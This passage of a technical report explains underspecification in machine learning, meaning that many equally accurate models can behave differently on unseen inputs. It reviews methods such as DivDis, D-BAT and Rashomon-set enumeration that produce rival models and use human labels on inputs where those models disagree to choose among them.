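# Choosing among equally accurate models with human feedback on ambiguous examples

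## Why can training data leave open which model is right?

A machine learning model learns a rule from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with animal names. Developers hold back some of the examples, measure the finished model's accuracy on them, and usually keep the model that scores best. Often, many models score about equally well on the held-back examples but behave differently on kinds of input that the examples did not include, which researchers call underspecification. One way to deal with it is to find the inputs on which the equally accurate models give different outputs, ask people what the output should be, and keep a model that matches their answers. The answers supply evidence that the training data lack, such as which model treats two groups of patients alike, or which one still works on photographs from a different source.

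### Cows on grass and camels on sand

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with a set of photographs in which every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. One classifier that fits these photographs recognises the animal, and another recognises only the background. Both classify every training photograph correctly, and every held-out photograph too, because those come from the same set. More photographs of cows on grass would not show which classifier the developer wanted. A single label on a photograph of a cow in a desert would, because the animal classifier outputs "cow" and the background classifier outputs "camel".

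The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but should not decide the output. Medical data also contain spurious features. For example, many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting drains but then do worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be useful.

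### The candidate set

Let $p$ be the distribution that the labelled examples come from, $\mathcal{F}$ the collection of models that the developer could end up with, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the risk of a model $f$, meaning its average loss on fresh examples from $p$. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate. The candidate set, which Lee and colleagues call the ε-optimal set, contains every model whose risk is at most some small number ε:

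$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to it even at ε = 0.

Held-out examples also come from $p$, and this is why they cannot separate the members. Take two models $f$ and $g$ with error rates of at most ε. Wherever they give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so

$$P(f(x) \neq g(x)) \le P(f \text{ wrong}) + P(g \text{ wrong}) \le 2\varepsilon$$

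With ε = 0.01 the two models differ on at most 2 held-out examples in 100, and with ε = 0 they never differ. A bigger held-out set only makes the estimates of their nearly equal error rates more precise.

That argument requires some models to come close to zero error, and many tasks are too noisy for that. Many papers therefore compare models with the best one available and include every $f$ with $\mathcal{L}(f) \le \mathcal{L}^* + \varepsilon$, where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest risk of any model in the collection. Two included models with error rates of 14% could then predict different labels on as many as 28% of ordinary held-out examples. The held-out labels for those examples still don't determine which model is better, because the two models make about the same number of mistakes on different examples.

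More data of the same kind does not settle which model is right. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves this for causal models, which specify how some variables determine others. Suppose two such models fit all the observations but differ on a share $d$ of possible interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value. Any learning method that sees only the observations will then, in the worst case, be wrong on an expected share of at least $d/2$ of those interventions, since no single output can be close to both models. This bound holds for any sample size, as long as the observations never include the situations in which the two models differ. In the paper's experiment, networks trained on 60,000 images of coloured digits made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits,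 the networks' outputs disagreed with labels based on the digit's shape 26% of the time, the same rate at which labels based on ink colour disagree with labels based on shape.

Statisticians knew about this phenomenon long before deep learning. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film, which gives several coherent accounts of the same events. The candidate set is therefore also called the Rashomon set. Breiman worried mainly about interpretation, since when many models fit the data, it is unclear which one's explanation to believe. He suggested averaging many good models into one, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) reasonably replies that many different averages may fit the data equally well too. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see a benefit in having so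 many equally accurate models, because a user can ask for one that is also fair and may not have to give up any performance to get it. The selection method depends on the candidate set containing such a model, which has to be checked empirically for each task.

### What changes when only the random seed changes

The idea took its present form in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which reports a large set of retraining experiments. The paper starts with a toy case that needs no neural network. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, the case count grows roughly exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The pair β = 0.5, D = 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day,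 and so does β = 0.35, D = 10. But the first pair implies two new infections per case and the second implies three and a half, so the epidemics would be very different. Two fits plotted in the paper matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network pipeline several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They checked that ordinary test accuracy stayed about the same, then ran stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to probe one particular behaviour. The table gives some of their results.

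| Pipeline | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger image classifier | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with heavily altered contrast: 46.2% accuracy, standard deviation 1.9 points |
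| BERT, a language model, scoring how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human scores of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in them: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | The same kind of correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

(The BiT runs also varied the way of drawing the initial weights, so they are not a pure test of the seed. The BERT runs combined five rounds of pretraining with twenty rounds of fine-tuning each.)

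Some of the hundred BERT models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and ordinary accuracy barely predicted which ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21 on the sentence task and 0.08 on the pronoun task. This variation matters more here than the low scores, because if the training data simply conflicted with the developer's purpose, every retrained model should fail in the same way. A developer who looked for a model that relied less on stereotypes could probably have found one without losing accuracy.

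Some behaviours varied less. For example, the ResNet-50 scores on artificially brightened images had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The medical results are less certain than those in the table. Ten retinal-scan models varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. But among ten skin-condition models, the variation looked systematic for only one of the skin types tested, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

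Choosing among equally accurate models cannot fix every failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the ink reflects information that is absent from the rest of the image, the most accurate model on those data has to use the ink, and a model that ignores it may be too inaccurate to be a candidate. The developer would then need different training data.

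In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 small networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. They measured ambiguity, the share of held-out inputs on which at least two models within the tolerance give different labels. Different starting weights often left fewer models within the tolerance than different data orderings did, but those models disagreed on more inputs. This is slightly surprising, because adding a model to a set can never lower its ambiguity. The number of equally accurate models is therefore a poor guide to how much the data leave open, and finding out requires comparing the models' outputs.

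### What a stated specification adds

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. The obvious remedy is a stated specification, in which developers write down the missing requirement before choosing a model, in a form that would let a test show a violation.

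For example, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Clinicians expect that a more advanced cancer stage should never raise predicted survival if everything else stays the same. A neural network and a tree-based model trained on the same data both broke this rule, in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should behave like this, built the answers into training as constraints, and report no loss of performance.

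Fairness and robustness requirements usually take the form of a number to keep high or low. Demographic parity holds when a model gives the favourable decision to the same share of people in every group, whatever their true labels. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of true positives that the model recognises:

$$\left| P(f(x)=1 \mid y=1, \text{group } a) - P(f(x)=1 \mid y=1, \text{group } b) \right|$$

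If a lending model approves 80% of one group's applicants who would repay and 60% of another's, the gap is 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues introduced the requirement that the two shares be equal, according to *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017). Individual fairness requires that similar people, or similar inputs, get similar treatment.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose that 5 of every 100 cows stand on sand and 5 of every 100 camels stand on grass. The background classifier then has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Researchers use worst-group accuracy both to choose models and to report their performance, but it only measures accuracy on the examples sampled from each group. In the experiments of *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning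 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a competing method did slightly better on the original data, but its performance fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group shifted.

These requirements differ in how much human input it takes to check them. Demographic parity can be checked without labels, using only the model's outputs and each person's group. Measuring the equal-opportunity gap or worst-group accuracy also requires correct labels, which human answers can provide. Checking individual fairness requires a judgment about which people count as similar.

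### Disputed examples and contested examples

The word "ambiguous" has two meanings in this literature. Lee and colleagues use it for examples on which the candidate models give different outputs, such as the cow in the desert, which any person can see is a cow. Other researchers use it for examples on which people give different answers. In this report, the first kind of example is called disputed and the second contested. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use both distinctions to sort test images into four profiles, which the animal photographs can illustrate.

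| | People agree | People give different answers (contested) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates give the same output | A cow on grass | A blurred animal on grass that every candidate labels "cow" |
| Candidates give different outputs (disputed) | A clear photograph of a cow in a desert | A blurred animal on sand |

The method works best on the clear photograph of the desert cow, because people agree on the answer and it counts against every candidate that outputs "camel". With the blurred animal on sand, the candidate that survives depends on who happens to answer, and the developer may mistake one person's guess for a fact. The blurred animal on grass doesn't affect the choice between candidates, since they all give the same output. But people find that output doubtful, and comparing the models won't reveal the problem.

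The evidence is mixed on whether models disagree about the same examples that people do. Singh and Pakrashi found that on about half of the images in one benchmark, eight vision models agreed unanimously while the human annotators were divided. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), however, language models disagreed with one another far more on texts that also divided people. A developer therefore cannot tell from the models' outputs whether people would also disagree about an example that divides the models, and has to ask more than one person to find out.

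### The procedure

In outline the method has four steps.

1. The developer produces rivals: several models that fit the training data about equally well, either by retraining with new seeds or with methods that deliberately push the models apart.
2. The developer runs all of them on a target pool, a collection of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be used, and picks out the disputed examples. Models that agree on every input in the pool count as the same model from here on, so a pool without desert photographs cannot expose a background classifier.
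3. People say what the right output is for some of the disputed examples.
4. The developer selects the candidate that best matches the answers, and then audits it against the stated specification on examples that played no part in the selection.

Developers should not skip the audit, even though it is easy to skip. D'Amour and colleagues found that a language model's score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, so a model that handles desert cows correctly may still fail a requirement that nobody checked. They also point out that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. When developers retrain, even with the same code and data, they have to repeat the audit.

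## How are rival models that fit the data equally well produced?

The easiest way to get several equally accurate models is to retrain the same network with different random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did. But a new seed mostly changes how heavily a model uses the features that training already favours, so a developer who needs a model that ignores the background of a photograph could retrain for a long time without getting one. Several research groups have therefore changed the training procedure to force the models to differ.

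### Why new seeds give too little variety

Neural networks have a simplicity bias. When an easy feature and a hard feature predict the label equally well, the network tends to learn the easy one and ignore the other. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a car or truck below. In the training data, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. At test time, they paired the images at random and counted the vehicle as the correct label. Over five seeds, ordinary training reached 50.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.0, the score expected from a classifier that uses only the digit. Training with more seeds would presumably have produced more classifiers that rely on the digit.

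Lee and colleagues found a similar lack of variety on an artificial problem with three input features. The networks they trained independently all used a roughly equal mix of the three, so none showed what a rule based on one feature would do.

### DivDis: several heads that must not predict one another

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis (short for "Diversify and Disambiguate"), trains all the rivals at once inside one network. A shared body turns each image into a list of features, and several small output layers, called heads, each turn that list into a label. Each head is one candidate. Every training step uses a batch of labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled examples from the target pool, and minimises a loss with three parts:

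$$\sum_i C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i R_i$$

The subscripts $i$ and $j$ number the heads, and the developer sets the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The first part, $C_i$, is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. It keeps every head accurate on the labelled data, the only data it applies to.

The second part is the mutual information between the outputs of two heads on the target pool, which measures how much one head's output reveals about the other's:

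$$I_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the output of head $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first distribution gives how often each pair of outputs occurs together, and the second gives how often it would occur if the two heads were independent. Suppose the pool has 100 photographs, 25 each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four possible pairs of labels occurs 25 times, as it would if the heads were independent, so the penalty is zero. If both heads classify by background, they always agree, and the penalty is log 2, the maximum for two equally common labels.

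Rewarding the heads for giving opposite answers, though seemingly simpler, would favour a head that reverses the background head's answers and so still uses only the background. This reversed head disagrees with the background head on all 100 pool photographs, while the animal head disagrees on only 50. A penalty on mutual information treats total opposition like total agreement, because in both cases one head's output determines the other's. The reversed head therefore gets the full penalty of log 2.

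The third part, $R_i$, discourages a head from becoming independent of the others by giving the whole pool the same label. A head that always outputs "cow" is independent of every other head because its output carries no information about theirs. $R_i$ penalises a head when the mix of labels it outputs on the pool differs from an expected mix, usually the one in the training data. The developer has to guess this mix, but a bad guess did limited harm in the one test of it, on a bird classification task. Worst-group accuracy was still close to 80% when the expected share of one class was set to only 10%.

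A training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the heads were almost identical at first and began to differ after about 100 steps, once they fitted the labelled data. The developer then uses labels for a small number of examples from the pool, 16 in most of the experiments, to pick a head.

### How well DivDis recovers the right feature

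The main test uses Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed those so that the background predicted the label perfectly, and called the result Waterbirds-CC, for complete correlation. Their target pool was the original validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

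| Method on Waterbirds-CC | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Group DRO, which trains on the group with the highest loss | 47.1% |
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
| Two independently trained networks, with labels to select the better one | 36.0% |
| DivDis, two heads | 82.4% |

The row for two independent networks with selection is the most useful comparison, because ordinary training and Group DRO used neither the pool nor the extra labels. Group DRO also cannot help when the training data contain no exceptions. Selection improved the two independent networks by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from having a different model to select.

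DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, where the misleading pattern arose naturally. The task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the labelled data. With about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method that used unlabelled images.

The chest X-ray result is much weaker. For patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, DivDis raised the AUC (the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it) from 0.717 to 0.737. The image pool was also unusually favourable, because the researchers had balanced it between images with and without drains. A hospital could do that only if it already suspected that drains were a problem and had marked which images showed them.

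On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the researchers built four versions with complete correlations between pairs of attributes. DivDis had the highest worst-group accuracy on three of them. On the fourth, where prominent cheekbones predicted wavy hair, it scored 67.1%, below ordinary training at 71.9%. On the original CelebA, whose training data contain exceptions to the correlations, it scored 55.0%. JTT, a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong, scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels and 40.6% without them. Lee and colleagues say that DivDis's heads won't differ if only one rule can fit the training data closely, and exceptions do rule out some alternative rules. This can't fully explain the low score on the original CelebA, though, since the original Waterbirds also has exceptions and DivDis scored 85.6% there.

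DivDis can also largely miss a feature that predicts the label. In one test, each input was a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle or other object, and all four predicted the training label. With four heads, the best head for each feature scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on the objects, where chance is 50%. A network that learned the objects directly reached 68.7%, so they were learnable. If the developer had wanted a model that used the object, selecting among these heads would have been nearly useless.

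### Other ways to build the candidate set

Damien Teney and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that needs no target pool. It compares how models use their inputs, through the gradient, a list of how much the output changes when each input feature changes slightly. As Pagliardini and colleagues describe it, training penalises the dot product of two models' gradients:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, g_1(x) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, g_2(x)$$

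Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of features that both classifiers, $g_1$ and $g_2$, receive. If $g_1$ responds to the animal's pixels and $g_2$ to the background's, the product is close to zero.

The method beat DivDis on the objects, the hardest part of the collage, scoring 58.4% with 16 models, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it does better still with up to 96. But when they doubled the width and height of the collages, it found only the handwritten digits. On Waterbirds-CC, their version of it scored 33.4%, no better than the plain ensemble. Pagliardini and colleagues suspect that two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still encode the same information, for instance by using different pixels of the background. Both groups were evaluating a rival to their own method, and Pagliardini and colleagues tested only two classifiers at a time.

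Their own method, D-BAT, does reward opposition. It trains the first model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model to fit the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first model on the pool. With two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_k(y)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to label $y$. If the first model is certain of "cow", the penalty is about 0.1 when the second gives "camel" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives it 0.1.

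The argument for this starts from the worst case. Nobody can measure the first model's error on unlabelled data. But if the right model $h^*$ is somewhere in the candidate set, the first model $h_1$ cannot be further from it than from the most distant member:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h_2 \in \text{candidate set}} \mathcal{L}(h_1, h_2)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the pool when one model's outputs serve as labels for the other. Searching for the most distant member gives the developer a rival and an estimate of how wrong the first model could be. The researchers prove that this works perfectly in a small idealised case where colour and shape both predict the label, the first model has learned colour, and the pool contains only inputs on which the two conflict. The second model then learns shape.

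D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on coloured digits, where colour was the misleading feature. On the images of digits and vehicles, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the pool contained frogs, cats and other objects in place of cars and trucks. On Camelyon17, it rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and to 88.8% with images from another hospital. On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of household objects, the change was no larger than the noise. These scores also involve some selection, since the researchers chose the better of two models by its accuracy on labelled validation images.

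The D-BAT paper describes a weakness in the method. If the second model can easily tell pool images from training images, it can use the first model's rule on the training images and reverse it on the pool images. It then disagrees with the first model on all the pool images without learning a new feature. Larger networks did this more easily, and the researchers had to reduce the penalty's weight to as little as one millionth.

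For small decision trees, the developer can skip the search and list every candidate. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions about the input, and a sparse tree has only a few. According to *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025), the TreeFARMS algorithm by Xin and colleagues was the first to enumerate all sparse trees whose loss is within ε of the best.

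The full list contains many duplicates. A tree that splits on age and then on smoking can divide patients in exactly the same way as one that splits on smoking first. If every tree counted when deciding which examples are disputed, a rule that can be written in many ways would count many times. Nguyen and colleagues therefore group trees that give the same labels and keep one from each group. Lists like this suit tables with a modest number of columns. A network flexible enough to produce any labelling could sort 100 unlabelled photographs into two classes in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$, all of them compatible with the training data.

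### When the right model is missing

Selection can only return a model that is already among the candidates, so if every head relies on some feature of the background, even perfect human answers will only identify the least bad of them. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* and test how often it matters for DivDis and D-BAT. They assume that the selector always picks the best available model, so their results are an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve with the same candidates.

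Whether D-BAT or DivDis works better depends heavily on the composition of the target pool. Benoit and colleagues describe it by the spurious ratio, the share of pool examples on which the misleading rule gives the right label. At a ratio of 0, every cow is on sand and every camel on grass, so the animal classifier contradicts the background classifier on every photograph. D-BAT works best here because it rewards opposition. At 0.5 the two classifiers are independent, which suits DivDis. This explains how the papers on both methods can report good results even though the two penalties reward different things.

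Each method finds a different rule when the ratio is not its best one. In a two-dimensional problem with straight-line classifiers, the researchers prove that D-BAT at a ratio of 0.5 returns the misleading rule reversed. A version of DivDis that trains one model after another returns a diagonal compromise between the two rules at a ratio of 0. On the digit-and-vehicle images, a badly matched pool lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. As the ratio approached 1, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance, because the pool then resembles the training data and contains hardly any disputed examples.

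The effect was smaller on CelebA photographs, where hair colour was the label and gender was the misleading feature. As the ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, D-BAT's average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while the DivDis version's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both lost around ten points or more when the ratio reached 1, so a moderate mismatch may be tolerable in practice, but a pool without exceptions is not. Estimating the ratio in advance is hard because it requires labels and a suspicion about which feature is misleading.

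The starting network mattered even more. Benoit and colleagues kept Waterbirds-CC fixed and changed the network's architecture and pretraining (earlier training on ImageNet, a large general image collection).

| Starting network | Ordinary training | DivDis, best head | D-BAT, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 22.7% | 57.2% |
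| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels by filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 11.9% | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 25.0% | 15.0% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. A coin flip would score 50%, so in several of these cases human feedback could not have produced a usable classifier. The standard DivDis set-up scored 70.5%, well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. The rerun isn't an exact replication, because it used another version of the dataset and left out the usual random alterations of training images, but it suggests that the original number depends on such details.

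A developer can't just adopt the network that performed best in this comparison, because the ranking changed on Office-Home. There, the ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels came first by a wide margin. With that network, ordinary training reached 75.9%, D-BAT 79.2% and the best DivDis head 70.7%.

The best network can change with the pool of unlabelled data, even when the labelled data stay the same. In one experiment, the correct rule coincided on the training set with two artificial rules, one easy for a simple fully connected network to learn and the other easy for a ResNet-18. When D-BAT used one unlabelled pool, the simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%. With a different pool, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%.

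Adding heads didn't improve the results. With the second-best starting network for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, the best head scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. With the best starting network, performance dropped as the number of heads increased towards 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training handles the penalty badly when it averages over so many pairs of heads, so a better loss might make extra heads more useful.

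In theory, even a large and diverse set of models is not guaranteed to contain a good one unless something else steers training towards sensible rules. For a pool of $N$ examples (for values of $N$ at which its construction exists), the paper shows that $2N - 1$ models can all differ from one another on at least half the pool while none of them is right on more than half. For example, if the pool is two photographs of cows, three models can label them cow and camel, camel and cow, and camel and camel. Any two of these models differ on at least one photograph, and none labels both correctly.

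In practice, training favours regular rules, though not always the right ones. Benoit and colleagues measured the agreement on new images between two fresh networks trained on the same head's labels. On one image task, agreement was 0.63 for random labels and 0.83 for the correct labels. The models that DivDis and D-BAT found scored 0.81 and 0.82, so they had learned regular rules, but they labelled only 57% and 60% of test images correctly.

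A developer may be able to tell when the right model is missing from the candidates. If the best candidate still contradicts people on many of the disputed examples, the developer needs to add new models, because asking people more questions to choose among the existing ones won't help. This check fails when all the candidates make the same mistake, since an example they agree on is not disputed. Also labelling some randomly chosen examples from the pool would catch these shared mistakes, if they are common enough.

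It is unclear how far these results apply to the much larger pretrained models in use in 2026. The networks in the table have fewer than 100 million weights and were trained only on ImageNet before the task. Broader pretraining might make the right feature easier for a head to learn, as ImageNet pretraining did for the ResNet-50. But larger networks might also disagree more easily without learning anything new, as Pagliardini and colleagues observed with D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues suggest building each candidate from a different architecture and a different kind of pretraining. This would take more compute than adding heads to one network, but the candidates would be less likely to fail in the same way.

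## Which examples should people be asked about, and how many answers are needed?

Once a developer has several equally accurate models and a pool of unlabelled inputs, the number of labels needed to choose between the models depends mostly on which inputs people label. One label on a well-chosen input that the models disagree about may rule out half of them. The label counts below assume that every answer is correct. The experiments come close to this because the researchers used labels already in their datasets instead of asking new people. If people made mistakes or disagreed with each other, more labels would be needed.

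### Why three answers can be enough for eight models

Suppose eight models remain and one labels everything correctly. If four label a photograph "cow" and four label it "camel", a person's answer rules out four. A second photograph that splits the remaining four evenly leaves two, and a third leaves one. A question with two possible answers is not guaranteed to rule out more than half of the models, so finding the correct one among $n$ takes at least $\log_2 n$ answers in the worst case, rounded up, or ten for a thousand models. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove the same minimum for their causal models, even when each question depends on the earlier answers.

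Reaching the minimum requires a pool with photographs that split the remaining models about evenly. If every photograph separates just one model from the rest, eight models can take seven questions and a thousand can take 999. Questions can also be redundant. A second photograph of a cow in a desert will probably divide the models the same way as the first, in which case its answer rules out no more models.

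In practice, even the best model makes mistakes. If it is right on 90% of disputed photographs, and the developer discards a model after one wrong output, the developer will discard the best model within three questions about 27% of the time. Practical methods therefore count each model's right and wrong outputs, or keep a probability for each model, which takes more labels than the halving argument suggests.

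### What random labelling costs

The simplest approach is to label random inputs from the pool and keep the model with the fewest errors. Lee and colleagues work out how many labels are enough. With $N$ models, a difference of $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best and second-best, and an accepted probability $\delta$ of choosing the wrong one, the number is

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

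The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a random sample's average is far from the true average. After $m$ labels, the chance that one model's measured error rate is off by more than $\Delta/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. If no measurement is off by that much, the best model still has the lowest measured error rate. Adding up these bounds for all $N$ models and setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

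For two models with a gap of 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 55 labels. With a gap of 0.05 it gives about 3,500, because the number of labels is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Eight models with a gap of 0.4 need only about 72 labels, so the number of models matters much less than the gap.

The formula overestimates the number of labels needed because it treats each model's error rate as a separate measurement, even though most inputs affect both rates equally. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of a two-class pool, and the better one is right on three quarters of those inputs. Their error rates differ by 0.05, so the formula gives 3,500 random labels. On the disputed inputs alone, the better model is right 75% of the time and the other 25%, a gap of 0.5, so about 35 labels are enough. A developer who labelled the pool at random would find about 35 disputed inputs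 among the first 350. Selecting the disputed inputs beforehand requires no labels and would reduce the number needed from about 350 to about 35.

Lee and colleagues point out that random labelling does have a practical advantage. People can do it before the candidate models exist, because the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the models.

### Ranking inputs by the distance between predictions

To choose among its heads, DivDis scores each input $x$ in the pool by the total distance between their predictions:

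$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the output of head $i$, such as the probability it gives to "cow". Suppose three heads give probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for a cow in a desert. The differences between pairs of heads are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6 if each pair counts once. For a cow on grass with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97, the total is 0.14. The developer labels the inputs with the highest totals and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

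Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two ways of training on the extra labels. One added labelled images that break the misleading pattern to the training data. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network normally and then refitted its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On the Waterbirds and CelebA tasks with complete correlations, DivDis with 4 labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. This is plausible, since a few labels can show which of two trained classifiers is right but are a weak basis for fitting a new one. The comparison also somewhat favours DivDis, because it used a pool of unlabelled images that the other two methods did not.

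On the images that combine a digit with a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better of two heads, while random labelling needed about 32. The better head scored a little over 75% on this task and a digit classifier scores 50%, so the formula for random labelling gives roughly 140 labels. This bound guarantees success for any pair of models with that gap, and a particular pair can be much easier to separate.

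Nearly all of these experiments used two heads, so any input on which the heads differ is useful to ask about. With more heads, the ranking can waste labels because the developer picks all the inputs at once. For example, if two of four heads respond to the animal and two to the background, the desert cows have the highest totals and may fill the whole list. Labeling them would eliminate the background heads but not determine which animal head is better. A developer could avoid this by asking in rounds and recalculating the distances among the remaining heads after each round.

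Another risk is that the highest totals go to inputs on which the heads confidently disagree. The head that is most accurate on those inputs may do worse on less clear-cut ones. Labeling a random sample of the inputs on which the heads disagree would show whether this happens.

### Counting votes, and what duplicates do to the count

Query by committee is an older technique that treats the models as voters and asks about the input where the vote is most evenly divided. One common measure is vote entropy:

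$$-\sum_{y} \frac{v(y,x)}{|C|} \log \frac{v(y,x)}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of models in the committee and $v(y,x)$ is the number that give input $x$ the label $y$. Eight models that split four against four have a vote entropy of 0.69, and a split of seven against one has 0.38. When everyone agrees it is zero.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, UNREAL, uses vote entropy, with the candidate decision trees as the committee. Duplicate trees can distort the vote. Suppose the candidates represent four different rules, one of which appears as seven equivalent trees and the others as one tree each. A patient who splits the rules two against two is the best one to ask about, but splits the ten trees eight against two, giving an entropy of 0.50. A patient who separates the repeated rule from the other three splits the trees seven against three, giving an entropy of 0.61, and would be chosen first.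 UNREAL keeps only one tree per rule, so it would ask about the first patient.

After each answer, UNREAL adds the new example to the training data and lists the near-optimal trees again. Its final output is the trees' majority vote, so it serves more to improve a predictor than to choose one. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on five small datasets, including flower measurements, artificial logic puzzles and records used to predict reoffending. Committees of near-optimal trees consistently did better than a committee drawn from a random forest (a large collection of randomly varied trees), by up to 20% on one of the puzzles.

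Removing the duplicates mattered less than expected, and the version that kept them sometimes did slightly better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that complicated rules can be written as more trees, so keeping duplicates gives those rules extra weight, which may occasionally help. They also observed that the number of distinct rules usually shrank towards a few as labels came in, even while the number of trees kept growing. A developer who tracked only the number of trees would therefore misjudge how much remained to be settled. Nguyen and colleagues also claim faster convergence in theory in their abstract, but in the main text they leave the proof to future work.

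The tolerance ε also affects which questions are asked. A very small ε fills the committee with near-copies of the best tree, while a large one admits poor trees whose disagreements aren't worth resolving. On one dataset the best value was 0.016. Nguyen and colleagues set ε once at the start but acknowledge that the best value may change as labels accumulate.

### Asking what would most change the choice

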